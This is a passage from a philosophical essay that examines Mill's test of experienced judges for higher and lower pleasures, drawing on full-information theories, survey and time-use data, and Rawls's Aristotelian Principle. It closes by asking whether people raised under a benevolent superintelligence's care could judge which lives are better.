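Many later philosophers kept Mill's idea but replaced his experienced judges with a fully informed version of the person herself. According to these full-information accounts, what is good for a person is what she would want if she knew all her options, including what each would be like to live. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) credits Mill's test with helping to inspire these accounts, and lists Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton among those who developed or endorsed them.

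On such an account, Ellen's judge is Ellen herself, improved by experience of both the mathematics and the garden, rather than a panel of mathematicians. This avoids the difficulty of applying other people's preferences to her. Rosati (1995) calls the improved self an "Ideal Advisor". She notes that the idea seems to provide a standard for comparing even very different lives, although nobody could consult it when choosing.

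The word "advisor" fits Railton's version best. An Ellen who had spent years in research might want to spend the afternoon on a hard topology problem, but this does not show that doing so would be good for the actual Ellen, who could not understand the problem. Railton therefore asks what the informed Ellen would want the actual Ellen to want.

David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should care whether they are informed. People replace the battery in a watch because the watch is supposed to track the time, which does not depend on the watch. If the reading on the watch *made* it three o'clock, a flat battery would do no harm. Enoch concludes that improving the judge makes sense only if there is already a fact for her to get right. That would favour the evidential reading of Mill.

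Sobel replies that people need the information so that their desires respond to the options as they really are. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order. They can do this without believing that one flavour is the right one for her to like. This is a good answer to Enoch, but lives are much harder to test this way, because nobody can remove the effects of one childhood before trying another life.

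### Why one judge may not be able to compare every life

Brandt proposed a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person calls to mind every relevant fact, vividly and repeatedly, and whatever she still desires at the end is rational for her to desire. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, objected that people can represent the same facts in different ways, with different effects on what they want. Ellen could picture research as nine failures for every success, or as a success that usually takes ten attempts. Both pictures are accurate and can be vivid, yet one might put her off and the other attract her. If she lived the life herself, she would not have to rely on a description.

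Rosati objects that no single person may be able to live all the lives in question. In a review of her paper, Kurt Norlin discusses a person who makes his friends uncomfortable by freely pointing out their faults. To grasp their discomfort, an advisor needs emotional capacities that the person himself may lack. But his frankness is easy and pleasant for him partly because he does not notice them wince. An advisor can therefore know his life as he knows it only by failing to notice their discomfort, which is an important fact about that life. Similarly, the fool's peace of mind may depend on his never having asked the questions that trouble Socrates. Rosati adds that even an advisor with all the necessary capacities might care about such different things that the person would have no reason to care what she wants for him.

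In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel considers how a judge might come to know the lives. She could read reports about them, but some things can be learned only from experience, such as the taste of pineapple. So it seems she must live the lives herself.

If a judge lives several lives one after another and remembers them all, the earlier lives will change the later ones. Sobel's example is an Amish person who does not know what other options the wider society offers. A judge who has already been a banker in New York cannot find out what it is like to be that person, because not knowing about those options is part of that person's life. If she is Amish first, she avoids this problem, but she will then experience life as a banker as someone who grew up without cars or television.

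Plato had described a simpler way in which the order of people's experiences affects how pleasant they seem. He wrote that someone carried up from the bottom of the world to the middle will think he has reached the top if he has never seen what is above him. He also noted that sick people say nothing is sweeter than health, though they did not notice this when they were well. A soldier home from a war and an actor whose career has just ended could live in identical cottages, and the soldier might find the quiet blissful while the actor found it empty.

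It might help if the judge lost her memory after each life and recovered all her memories at the end. She would then have lived each life as it should be lived, but she would still have to compare them as someone with a particular character. If she has Socrates' tastes, she will remember the fool's day as silly, and if she has the fool's tastes, she will remember the hours Socrates spent puzzling over definitions as tedious.

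She could try judging from the point of view of each life in turn. Suppose she has been a sailor, a monk and a chemist, and that she ranks the three lives like this:

| Point of view | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sailor | Sea | Monastery | Laboratory |
| Monk | Monastery | Laboratory | Sea |
| Chemist | Laboratory | Sea | Monastery |

By two votes to one she prefers the sea to the monastery, the monastery to the laboratory, and the laboratory to the sea, so her preferences form a circle. In *Against utilitarianism*, an online outline of Sobel's argument and the replies to it, Gwern reports Stephen Campbell's suggestion that the judge compare lives in pairs and use points to break ties and circles. But if a first place earns two points and a second place one, all three lives tie at three points. These rankings are invented, and a real judge's might agree better, but a defender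 of full information needs some reason to expect that they would.

Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the human limitations full-information theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". People love what they love partly because they have had one upbringing, one temperament and a short time to live. A judge without these limits may know more than anyone else but have no settled point of view from which to prefer anything. Loeb (1995) concluded that philosophers should abandon the full-information approach altogether. Mill's defenders don't need to go that far, since he never asked his judges to know every life, though he did ask them to know two very different ones.

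### Experiences that change what people want

The philosopher L. A. Paul describes a related problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences, such as tasting durian fruit for the first time, teach people something they could not have learned in any other way. Some also change what people care about. Paul calls an experience transformative if it does both, and her main everyday example is having a first child. People deciding whether to become parents do not know what it will be like for them, and they cannot simply go by their present preferences, because becoming a parent may replace those preferences.

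She also imagines that people can become vampires. Those who have all say that it is marvellous, that they would never go back, and that no mere human can understand why. They seem to be ideal witnesses by Mill's standards, because they have lived both lives and agree about which they prefer. Yet it would be reasonable to hesitate before trusting them, because the bite may have caused their preference without teaching them anything about which life is better. A critic of Mill can say that education changed Socrates's preferences in the same way.

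The comparison with vampires is unfair in one respect, because education gives people new things to enjoy that others can check for themselves, while the vampires can only report that they are delighted. Someone who has learned to follow a fugue can point out the second voice as it enters, and a patient friend can learn to hear it too. But schools also shape taste through praise and habit, and people who have worked for years to appreciate something have a motive to believe the effort was worthwhile.

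We can find out how much a change of life shapes the verdict by comparing people who have moved in opposite directions. Imagine a study in which 100 people spend ten years in study and then ten in an easy life by the sea, and another 100 do the reverse. If 80 in each group prefer whichever life came second, their preferences are no evidence that either life is better. If 60 of those who studied first and 90 of those who studied last prefer study, the order makes a difference, but most people in both groups still prefer study.

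This is the ice-cream tester's method, but it can remove only part of the problem, because both groups have been educated by the time they give their verdicts. Those who studied last remember the sea with educated minds, and those who studied first were already educated when they lived there.

### Childhood, idle spells and partial acquaintance

A reader of the website AskPhilosophers raised a more radical objection in 2007, arguing that nobody can imagine being Socrates because anyone who had Socrates' wisdom would be Socrates. Fosl (2007) replied that people judge what will make others better off all the time, when they bring up children, choose presents or tell a friend not to marry someone. He also defended Mill's judges on the grounds that every wise person was once a child and has probably been a fool, and so has some experience of the lower pleasures.

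Childhood is useful evidence because it comes before the education that might distort the comparison. But adults remember it dimly and with adult minds, and a child's contentment differs from a fool's because children learn something new almost every day and expect to grow up. Idle spells in adult life are easier to remember, but a fortnight on a beach is pleasant partly because it follows months of work and will soon end. An educated person therefore has some idea of an idle life, but she may not know what forty years of it would be like.

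She may not need to know that much. McAleer notes in *Plato's 'Republic'* that Socrates also asks for a competent judge earlier in book 9, to report on how happy a tyrant is, but the qualifications there are different. The judge must be able to enter in thought "into the very soul and temper of a man", and must have lived in the tyrant's house and seen how he behaves with the people close to him. Socrates does not require the judge to have been a tyrant. Someone who has shared a house with a contented brother for twenty years may have better evidence about such a life than someone who has tried it for a week.

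Gwern makes a similar point against Sobel, whose argument he thinks assumes that the judge must never be wrong. Without that assumption, a judge who knows the lives imperfectly can still be worth listening to. Murphy likewise suggests that a theory requiring less information might escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. This is a good reply on the evidential reading. It helps the constitutive reading less, because on that reading only better-informed judges could show that the judges were mistaken, and Sobel doubts that there could be such judges.

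Other replies that Gwern collects weaken the requirement. Campbell thinks a ranking of lives can be accurate without being precise, as people's rankings of ice cream are. Anton Tupa doubts that knowing what an experience is like has much to do with evaluating it, and thinks a judge who knows enough facts about a life could assess it without taking up its point of view. Tupa seems right about a life that is plainly miserable. One commenter on Gwern's outline imagines Alice, whose whole life is one day spent with a good book, and Bob, whose whole life is one day of being beaten up by baboons. We can tell that Alice's life is better without having lived Bob's. But when both lives are pleasant, much of what the judge has to find out is how each one feels to the person living it.

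Another commenter would accept that some lives are incomparable. If some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one life and others another, neither life is better for that person. Mill could accept this for a few pairs of lives, such as the sailor's and the monk's, but not for those of Socrates and the fool.

Comparing two periods of one person's life is also easier than comparing the lives of two different people. Someone looking back on her thirties and forties has kept most of her memories and many of her tastes. To compare her life with a stranger's, she must allow for the stranger's different tastes. Economists and philosophers, following John Harsanyi, have tried to do this with "extended preferences", which are roughly preferences about being in someone's situation *with that person's preferences*. Greaves and Lederman (2016) examine this proposal and its difficulties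 in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*.

### A pianist who stops for ten years

In another imaginary case, Nora plays the piano professionally until she is thirty-five, practising five hours a day. Then she stops, though nothing is wrong with her hands, and goes to work in a bakery. At forty-five she starts again, and by forty-seven she plays nearly as well as before.

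Her opinion of the two lives changes over these years. At thirty-six she is delighted to have stopped, but much of this is relief, the effect Plato described in people recovering from illness. At thirty-eight she misses the piano badly. At forty-four she hardly thinks about it and says the bakery suits her better. By then she may no longer be a competent judge, because Mill wants judges who are equally capable of enjoying both lives. She remembers that she loved playing, but if she sat down at a piano now, her playing would disappoint her.

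At forty-seven her evidence is much better. She can enjoy the piano again, and the bakery is still fresh in her memory. She has moved in both directions, so she can tell how much of her pleasure came from the change itself. She can also say whether she missed the applause, the company of other musicians or the playing. If she now prefers playing despite the hours of practice, that is good evidence that playing is better for her, and some evidence about people like her.

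But she cannot say what the bakery is like for Tom, who works beside her and has never learned an instrument. When a sonata comes on the radio, she hears what the left hand is doing, while he hears a pleasant noise. She knows that she was once good at something difficult and could probably go back to it. Tom has neither comfort, but he was never haunted by the piano either. She also cannot say how her forties would have gone if she had given up at nine, before she was any good.

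Like Ellen in her garden, Nora was still using most of her higher faculties at the bakery. She knows only the difference between using a particular gift and leaving it unused, in an otherwise fairly full life.

### How far judges of neighbouring lives can take us

Many of the choices people face, such as whether to keep up an instrument, take a more demanding job or retire early, are between lives about as similar as Nora's two. Other people have often tried both, so Mill's test can help, provided those choosing ask people who have moved in both directions and whose capacity to enjoy each life has not faded.

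Ellen's case is harder because she left mathematics at sixteen. A mathematician who gave up research for a garden at forty had, unlike her, already enjoyed twenty years of mathematics. Better witnesses would be people who stopped at eighteen and came back later, or who stayed a few years longer than she did and then left. A chain of such people could connect Ellen to the professional mathematician, with each person comparing two nearby stages. If all of them preferred the stage with more mathematics, this would be evidence about how the two ends of the chain compare, even though nobody had lived at both.

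The evidence gets weaker as the chain gets longer. If each of five comparisons has an independent 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 59 per cent. A series of preferences can also lead back to where it started, as in the example of the sailor, the monk and the chemist, so even a chain of sincere judges may not give a consistent ranking.

No such chain reaches the pig, and probably none reaches Mill's fool. At some point along the chain, people stop noticing that anything is missing, and those past that point can no longer judge unless they come back. This is a problem for the claim that no amount of contentment could make up for losing the higher faculties. That claim was most plausible about lives as far apart as Socrates' and the fool's, which judges are least able to compare. Socrates' refusal to change places is good evidence of how much he values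 his own life, but much weaker evidence of how good the fool's life is for the fool.

The constitutive reading faces a harder problem here than in the case of the islanders who had lost their last judge. There, its defenders could still appeal to what judges would have preferred. If nobody could know both lives, that appeal is unavailable, and on the constitutive reading it is not true that Socrates dissatisfied is better off than the fool satisfied.

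## Whether people who know both kinds of life prefer the higher

Nora can compare the piano with the bakery, but Mill also needed to know what people like her would say. He called it "an unquestionable fact" that competent judges prefer the life that employs their higher faculties, but he did not report asking anyone. Nobody has been offered the chance to become a pig or a fool, so readers who agree that they would refuse are predicting their own choice.

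Plato shared Mill's confidence in the philosopher's judgement, but he imagined some people choosing to live as animals. Hauskeller (2011), in *No Philosophy for Swine*, recalls the myth at the end of the *Republic*, in which the dead choose their next lives. Orpheus chooses to be a swan, Ajax a lion and Agamemnon an eagle. Mill could answer that people in extreme unhappiness will exchange their lot for almost any other, and these three had died wretchedly. But the story is a reminder that the preference for the higher life is open to question.

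### Books, chocolate and opera

Schaupp (2013), in *Books before Chocolate*, argues that Mill's defenders have overlooked a gap in his argument. Mill treated what people prefer as an empirical matter, but his evidence is inconclusive, and without better evidence his claim that some pleasures are of higher quality has no support.

Schaupp's title alludes to an example of Elizabeth Anderson's. Few people would give up reading for any amount of chocolate cake, which seems to favour Mill. But most people with a life of books and chocolate would also refuse to exchange it for an entirely pleasant life of books alone. Schaupp thinks this second refusal should make us hesitate, though she allows that Mill may have expected people to accept the exchange. The simplest explanation of both refusals is that people like variety. An educated person who became a fool would keep the pleasures of eating but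 lose those of reading, so she may refuse to become one because she would have fewer kinds of pleasure, even if she doesn't think reading is the better kind.

Saunders replies that a proper test makes people choose between the two pleasures, without the option of having both. He concedes that Mill's examples of the fool and the ignoramus do not do this, and that Mill was perhaps wrong to move from comparing pleasures to comparing ways of life. This reply saves the test but gives up Mill's most convincing evidence, people's refusal to become fools.

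Hauskeller compares sex with an evening at Mozart's *Magic Flute*. He thinks that people who prefer one pleasure to another must be willing to act on that preference, and that someone who loves both opera and sex will sometimes choose one and sometimes the other, depending on how long she has gone without each and whether she has already paid for the tickets. He adds that good books are always within reach, so if people consistently chose the pleasures of the intellect, most of them would never have sex. He is also "quite sure" that most people would take unlimited sexual pleasure over the prospect of Mozart, but he has no survey either. His own case supports a weaker claim, since he says that he would refuse to give up books for endless sex and would almost certainly refuse to give up sex for books.

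Saunders does not think a choice on a particular evening shows a considered preference. He also denies that sex is plainly a lower pleasure. Sex within a long and intimate relationship may engage a person's feelings and imagination in a way that a one-night stand does not, and Saunders notes that Harriet Taylor thought sex expressed what is highest in human nature. Similarly, one person drinks sparkling wine for the bubbles and the light-headedness, while another pays attention to the flavours and plans a meal around them. Saunders concludes that few pleasures are purely bodily or purely mental, and that we should let the judges say which are better.

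Asking people who have experienced both kinds of pleasure is a sensible way to rank them, but it can make Mill's factual claim that these judges prefer the higher pleasures trivial. If "higher" means only "preferred by the judges", the claim is true by definition. Mill therefore has to identify the higher pleasures in some other way first, and he did so by naming the faculties they use. The question is then whether experienced people prefer a life that uses those faculties more.

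### A premise Mill shared with his critics

Saunders thinks Schaupp faults Mill for failing at something he never attempted. Mill and critics such as Carlyle already agreed that poetry is better than push-pin, so Mill only had to show that a utilitarian could say so. Saunders compares this with Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion. Thomson grants her opponents that a foetus is a person and argues that abortion may still be permissible, and nobody complains that she hasn't proved that a foetus is a person.

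This is a convincing account of Mill's debate with Carlyle, but it does not help us draw a conclusion about Ellen, because the argument about her welfare requires that the judges really do prefer the life that uses the higher faculties. If they do not, a utilitarian who says they do can be consistent and still be wrong about what she has missed. The agreement between Mill and Carlyle is also weak evidence, since it shows only what a few very bookish men thought.

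Saunders does not claim otherwise. He points out that Mill, unlike Thomson, sincerely believed the premise he granted, and would have said that only experience could show it to be true. So we still need to test the premise against experience. To begin with, many educated people seem to spend their evenings on what Mill would have called lower pleasures.

### Weakness and the tender plant

Mill had two explanations for this. The first covers people who occasionally give in to temptation. He wrote that, from infirmity of character, they choose "the nearer good, though they know it to be the less valuable". For example, a woman who means to spend Friday evening with a novel might watch three episodes of a forgettable show instead. Mill pointed out that people show the same weakness when both pleasures are bodily, as when they ruin their health by overindulgence while knowing that health is the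 greater good, so he did not invent it to protect his theory.

Hauskeller finds it mysterious that people should fail to pursue what they know to be better for them. But such failures are familiar, and we can often recognize them. If a woman chooses a novel over television whenever she plans a week ahead, but chooses television whenever it is in front of her, its nearness probably explains her choice. If she also chooses television for an evening three months away, and is glad afterwards that she did, weakness of will is a poor explanation.

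Mill's second explanation concerns people who start out with "youthful enthusiasm for everything noble" and later sink into indolence and selfishness. He did not believe they chose this. He thought that in most young people the "very tender plant" of nobler feeling soon dies if their work and company do not exercise it. They then turn to inferior pleasures because these are the only ones they can get or can still enjoy. Mill blamed their circumstances more than their characters, since he said people lose their intellectual tastes for lack of time and opportunity to indulge them.

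Hauskeller thinks Mill contradicts himself here by saying first that people who choose the lower pleasure fully appreciate the higher one, and then that they have become incapable of it. But Mill is describing two groups. The woman with the novel still loves reading, though she neglects it on Fridays. Someone else may have stopped reading in his twenties and now finds novels dull. Hauskeller is right that this man can no longer fully appreciate what he has lost, but Mill attributes full appreciation only to people in the first group, like the woman.

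Mill is also less sure of these explanations than of the fact they are meant to defend, that people who know both kinds of life prefer the higher. He introduces the second explanation with "I believe". Oddly, he says only that "it may be questioned" whether anyone still open to both kinds of pleasure has ever calmly preferred the lower, though he had just called the preference for the higher unquestionable.

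### How the claim could turn out false

Hauskeller calls Mill's reasoning "blatantly circular". To find out which pleasures are better we must ask the competent judges, but Mill gives us no way to recognise a competent judge except by his preference for the better pleasures. If a professor of Greek retires to watch football, Mill can treat his choice as a sign that he has lost the capacity for higher pleasures, so no number of such professors could count against the claim that people who know both kinds prefer the higher.

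Mill requires a judge to be equally capable of enjoying both pleasures. This definition is not circular, because a person can enjoy both chess and tennis and prefer either. The argument becomes circular only when we infer from someone's preference for the lower pleasure that he has lost the capacity for the higher, so a defender of Mill needs another way to detect the loss.

Some disqualifications are easy to justify without relying on what the person prefers. Schaupp mentions deaf people who regard deafness and sign language as a distinct culture, which one might prefer to the hearing world. She thinks Mill would set aside their preference because they have not experienced both. One may dislike that answer, but whether someone has ever been able to hear is a matter of medical history, and people who lost their hearing as adults would qualify whichever life they preferred.

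It is harder to tell whether someone can still enjoy a thing. One could give the retired professor a month with the books he used to love, free of other duties, and ask him from time to time whether he is enjoying himself. If he follows the argument of the *Phaedo* but is bored throughout, he has lost the capacity to enjoy it, whatever he then says about football. If he enjoys the month greatly and still says he would rather have a life of football, he is a competent judge who disagrees with Mill. One would have to record whether he enjoyed the month before asking which life he prefers. The same check must apply to scholars who prefer scholarship, since some may no longer be able to enjoy anything else.

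Mill also thought that people become incapable of the higher pleasures before they devote themselves to the lower. Researchers could test this by following keen young readers for twenty years. If enjoyment usually faded before reading stopped, that would be evidence for Mill. If most readers stopped while they still enjoyed their books, and lost the taste only afterwards, he would be wrong about why people stop.

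Suppose that 100 people loved serious reading at twenty. At forty-five, 40 of them prefer a life with plenty of it and 60 prefer a life with almost none. Disqualifying all 60 because of their answer would make the verdict unanimous but meaningless. Suppose instead that we use the month of reading to disqualify only those who no longer enjoy it, and that all 40 who prefer the reading life can still enjoy both lives. If 50 of the 60 have lost the taste for reading, the remaining judges favour the reading life by 40 to 10. If only 15 have lost it, the remaining judges prefer the life with almost no reading by 45 to 40.

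Hauskeller objects that competent judges should not disagree at all, and that if a minority of them can prefer the lower pleasures, nothing guarantees that a majority won't. There is no such guarantee, but Mill's claim is worth testing because most judges could turn out to prefer the lower pleasures. Mill can't admit that possibility and also call the result unquestionable in advance.

### Mill's own loss of enjoyment

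Mill had once been in the professor's position. In the autumn of 1826, when he realised that the success of his reforms would not make him happy, he was already in what he called a "dull state of nerves", unable to take pleasure in what usually pleased him. Clark, who quotes the passage from the *Autobiography*, stresses that Mill's trouble was that he was no longer moved by things he had enjoyed, including books, music and debate.

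During those months Mill was not a competent judge by his own standard, but this did not show in a preference for lower pleasures. He knew he had lost his enjoyment because he tried the things he loved and felt nothing. This is the kind of independent evidence needed to answer the charge of circularity. He also recalled that he went on with his usual work mechanically, out of trained habit. A test of his skill would therefore have found nothing wrong, so the professor's examiners must ask about enjoyment as well as Plato.

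The case fits the tender-plant passage imperfectly, because Mill's intellect had never lacked exercise and his friends talked of little but ideas. He later thought that constant analysis had worn his feelings away. Clark, who blames Mill's one-sided education, interprets the tender plant as a sensibility that people can dull by abuse as well as by neglect. If he is right, a busy intellectual life can destroy the enjoyment of higher pleasures just as idleness can, and someone choosing between Ellen's garden and a career in research should take that risk into account.

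Mill's enjoyment also came back. He thought Wordsworth's poems moved him because they appealed to his love of the countryside, which was among the strongest of his "pleasurable susceptibilities". So a capacity for higher pleasures may seem dead when it is only dormant, and we might misclassify the professor after a month with the wrong books. After his recovery Mill went on choosing higher pleasures, with more poetry among them. He is one witness who was glad to regain his enjoyment, but he had felt almost nothing without it, so he could not compare his recovery with life as a contented fool.

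Some biographers have speculated that Mill knew little of sexual pleasure, though Saunders finds little evidence for this. If they are right, Saunders says, Mill's opinion on how it compares with the higher pleasures would count for little.

### Who acquires the taste

Mill's father chose his education for him, and Mill insisted that any child "of average capacity" and good health could have achieved what he did. His case is unusual, because most people who train a demanding taste already have some liking for it. Children who ask for violin lessons tend to be musical, and those who keep going tend to enjoy it. Thirty years later they may all say that nothing could replace music in their lives, but this tells us little about what lessons would have done for everyone else.

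In a hypothetical town of 200 children, 20 ask for violin lessons. All 20 come to enjoy playing, and as adults 16 of them, or 80 per cent, would rather keep their music than have back the free time it takes. If the town had instead taught all 200 for just as long, and 100 had come to enjoy playing, perhaps only 50 of those, or 50 per cent, would have made the same choice. Mill's test counts only people who enjoy the violin, so the competent judges are the 20 in the first case and the 100 in the second. Even so, the first result is too favourable, because those 20 were the keenest children to begin with.

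This matters less for someone as gifted as Ellen, but a great deal for Mill's larger hopes. He wrote that only "wretched education, and wretched social arrangements" prevent almost everyone from having a happy life of many and mostly active pleasures. To support this claim, he would need to know what happens when ordinary people get a better education, whether or not they would have asked for it.

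### What surveys of the good life have measured

Researchers have asked the public what makes a life go well, though they have not asked Mill's question. Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, recruited 1,253 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read one of 27 short stories about Richard, who was a painter, an investor or a footballer. The stories varied how happy he was, how much he had wanted his career, or how much he achieved in it. Participants then rated how well Richard's life had gone for him, from 1 (not well at all) to 7 (very well). Their average ratings were:

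| What the story varied | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 3.86 | 5.77 | 6.68 |
| Achievement | 5.42 | 5.95 | 6.71 |
| Getting what he wanted | 5.59 | 5.56 | 6.55 |

All three made a difference, but unhappiness lowered the ratings most. In a second study, 1,128 people read stories in which happiness conflicted with success or with getting what one wants. In one, Jenny is happy teaching ballet in a small town and bowling with her friends, although she has always wanted to be a famous ballerina in Paris. In another, she is that ballerina and is miserable. Characters who were happy but had not got what they wanted received an average rating of 5.57, and those who were happy but unsuccessful received 5.02. Characters who were successful but unhappy averaged 3.89, and those who had what they wanted but were unhappy averaged 3.71. Bronsteen and colleagues conclude that most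 people believe several things make a life good and that happiness matters most. They warn that the comparison is not exact, because the happy characters may not have been as happy as the successful ones were successful.

These ratings do not measure the preferences of competent judges, though they may seem to favour Bentham. The participants judged other people's lives, and nobody checked whether they had lived similar ones. The stories also varied fame and success, which are not the same as using one's higher faculties. Jenny uses her higher faculties in both lives, probably more happily when she is teaching.

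In *More than a feeling*, Robbins, Franks and von Keyserlingk (2018) found the opposite pattern when they asked about an animal. They recruited 502 Americans, also through Mechanical Turk, and analysed the answers of 473. Each participant read one of four descriptions of a chimpanzee called Sally. In two of them she lives in the jungle with her troop, in good health and with many offspring. In the other two she lives alone in a research facility, in poor health and on drugs. In each setting she feels either excellent or terrible almost all the time. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated her welfare at 4.02 when she felt terrible in the jungle and 2.94 when she felt excellent in the laboratory. They also agreed more strongly that the jungle life was worth living (5.32 versus 3.46).

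This result may support the view that a contented life can be a poor one. But the jungle Sally differs from the laboratory Sally in health, company, freedom and offspring, so the ratings cannot show which of these mattered to people, or whether the use of her faculties mattered at all. These differences may also explain why feelings counted for less than they did with Richard and Jenny, in whose stories no one was ill or caged. The participants also had even less experience of a chimpanzee's life than Mill's judges have of a pig's.

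Other surveys ask about the experience machine, an imaginary device that the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974. It gives people whatever experiences they like, such as writing a great novel, while they float in a tank. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, and in a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 77 per cent of professional philosophers said they would not plug in. But when Felipe De Brigard told students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and asked whether they would leave, about half wanted to stay. This suggests that people refuse to plug in partly because they are reluctant to change their lives.

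Nobody who answered these questions had lived both in the machine and outside it. The choice also isn't between higher and lower pleasures, since the machine can provide the feeling of proving a theorem as easily as that of eating cake. But the questions come close to testing whether people want to use their faculties or only to feel as if they were using them, and the argument about Ellen depends on the answer.

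Philosophers have experience of at least one higher pleasure, but Bourget and Chalmers's survey of them doesn't show whether they prefer the higher kind of life. It asked which theories of well-being they accepted, not which life they would rather have. As Bronsteen and colleagues report, 13 per cent accepted hedonism, 19 per cent a desire theory, and 53 per cent an "objective list" theory, on which some things are good for people regardless of how they feel about them. Philosophers' preferences might also be unrepresentative, since people who become philosophers usually liked philosophy in the first place.

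### What people do with their free time

Time-use surveys record what people do, so they avoid the problem of imaginary choices. The latest official American figures, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), show that in 2025 Americans aged 15 and over had 5.16 hours a day for leisure and sport and spent an average of 16 minutes a day reading. They spent almost ten times as long watching video, at 2 hours and 37 minutes a day, according to a calculation from the same survey by the advertising trade body VAB, reported in PPC Land's *VAB finds video holds 51% of US leisure time*.

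The ten-to-one ratio of television to reading measures how a whole population spends its time, not what people who can enjoy both would prefer on reflection. The average of 16 minutes of reading would be the same if one person in six read for 96 minutes and the rest not at all. Most of those who did not read that day may never have acquired the taste. Some who had acquired it were tired. Mill would have called this infirmity, but others would see it as an ordinary result of having a job. The categories do not match Mill's either, since a good film can demand more imagination than a bad thriller.

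Changes over time are a little more useful, because they include people who used to read. *Americans spend less time reading for fun and more time on screens* (El-Naas, 2025) describes a study of more than 230,000 Americans which found that reading for pleasure had fallen by 40 per cent over two decades. CBS News' *A third of Americans say they're reading fewer books* reports a June 2026 survey of 2,023 adults, a third of whom said they read fewer books for enjoyment than ten years earlier. About half of these said they were too busy, and about half said too many other things competed for their attention. More than a third said their attention span had got worse.

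These answers fit Mill's account of why people lose their intellectual tastes. He named lack of time as one cause, and a worse attention span sounds like the loss of a capacity. But people may say such things because they are embarrassed to admit that they like television better. The answers also don't show whether people's concentration got worse before or after they stopped reading, since someone who stopped because he preferred his phone would probably find it harder to concentrate on a book afterwards. Nobody tested whether the people who gave these answers could still enjoy a book.

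### The Aristotelian Principle and the man who counts grass

John Rawls offered a general reason to expect the preference that Mill took for granted. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he proposed the Aristotelian Principle, that other things being equal, people enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more as an ability develops or becomes more complex. On this principle, someone who can do both will usually prefer chess to draughts, and algebra to arithmetic. Rawls thought that more complex activities are more enjoyable because they offer more variety and novelty and leave more room for invention.

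If this is true, it explains why Mill's judges would keep using faculties they have trained, and it suggests that Ellen would have enjoyed mathematics more as she got better at it. But the principle applies equally to her gardening, which she has practised for years. It ranks activities by how much skill they require, so gymnastics or cooking can rank as high as philosophy. It also describes only a tendency, which other inclinations can outweigh. At twenty, Mill had abilities that few people have ever matched and took no pleasure in using them. Rawls supported the principle with everyday observation and the behaviour of children and some animals, and he thought evolution might explain it, but like Mill he had no survey.

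Rawls then imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. The man is intelligent and earns his living by solving hard mathematical problems. Rawls admitted that the man would surprise us and that we would look for an explanation, such as a fear of other people. But Rawls concluded that if this is the man's nature and nobody can change it, counting grass is good for him and a sensible plan for his life will centre on it.

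Mill's test excludes Rawls's grass-counter without circularity, even though he seems to be the counterexample Mill's critics need, an able mathematician who prefers something childish. Rawls says that counting grass is the man's *only* pleasure, so he can do mathematics but not enjoy it. For the same reason, the judges' preference for mathematics gives him no reason to stop counting.

Mill would find it harder to dismiss a man who delights in finishing a proof and still follows the latest work in his field, but would rather spend his life counting blades of grass. Rawls's principle implies that such people are rare. Mill could treat one such man as an eccentric exception, but not if careful testing showed that most people who know both pleasures share his preference.

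## Whether people raised under superintelligent care could be competent judges

The judges considered so far grew up in societies that needed people to use their minds. The professor of Greek had students to teach, and Nora still had to earn a living after she gave up the piano. A sufficiently capable artificial intelligence (AI) could remove that need. If people then grew up content under its care, it is not obvious who could judge whether their lives were better or worse than ours.

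### What the care includes

A superintelligence would be an AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly every kind of mental work. Suppose one looks after a whole population. It provides food, housing and safety, and cures illnesses. It also makes the important decisions, such as which laws to have, what to research and which treatment a patient should receive. It is benevolent and decides well, so people who follow its decisions come to no harm. Call this arrangement superintelligent care, and the people under it wards.

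Suppose also that the wards are not drugged, deceived or confined, since any of these would be objectionable for other reasons. They spend their days as they please and choose their own friends, hobbies and dinner, but nothing important would go worse if they chose badly.

This description does not say what happens to the wards' minds. The care could leave them untrained, educate them for no practical purpose, or enlarge their faculties beyond anything people have now. There would also be a first generation, who remembered life before the care began. Mill's conditions apply differently to each group:

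| Group | What they know | What they can enjoy | What might bias them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained wards | Only an easy life | Food, company, games, simple stories | Habit, and having nothing to compare |
| Educated wards | Study, art and friendship, but not serious responsibility | Most of the higher pleasures | Imagining responsibility as worse or grander than it is |
| The first generation | Both lives, but the care only as adults | Both at first, perhaps less as skills fade | Relief, nostalgia, pride in old skills |
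| Wards with enlarged faculties | Their own life, and ours from memory or records | Pleasures that nobody has now, perhaps fewer of ours | Tastes that came with the enlargement |

### Wards who never trained their faculties, and wards who did

The untrained wards, like the islanders after the death of the last woman who remembered the theatre, know only their own side of the question. Mill's test therefore excludes the opinion of a ward who says that nobody could want a better life, as well as that of a ward who says that she is bored and would rather have been a surgeon, so the wards' own testimony cannot show whether they are missing anything.

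People raised under superintelligent care would probably use their faculties more than Mill's fool does. They would fall in love, quarrel, tell stories and bring up children, all of which takes some feeling and imagination.

Asha, an imaginary educated ward, has read widely, plays the cello and knows enough medicine to diagnose a difficult case from the patient's notes, although the AI has already cured the patient by the time she sees them. She can compare poetry with push-pin as well as any of Mill's judges. A population of wards like her might even make a better panel than his. The AI could give every child the same education, whether or not the child asked for it, so the judges would no longer be only those who were keen to learn in the first place.

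But Asha does not know what it is like to make a diagnosis when the patient will die if she gets it wrong. She may imagine that doctors used to feel like heroes, or that they were frightened all the time, but she cannot check either idea against her own experience. So although she can rank the pleasures available under the care, she cannot compare that life with one of serious responsibility. Keeping promises to friends and raising a child would teach her something about responsibility, as long as the AI did not quietly correct all her mistakes.

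### Mill's good despot

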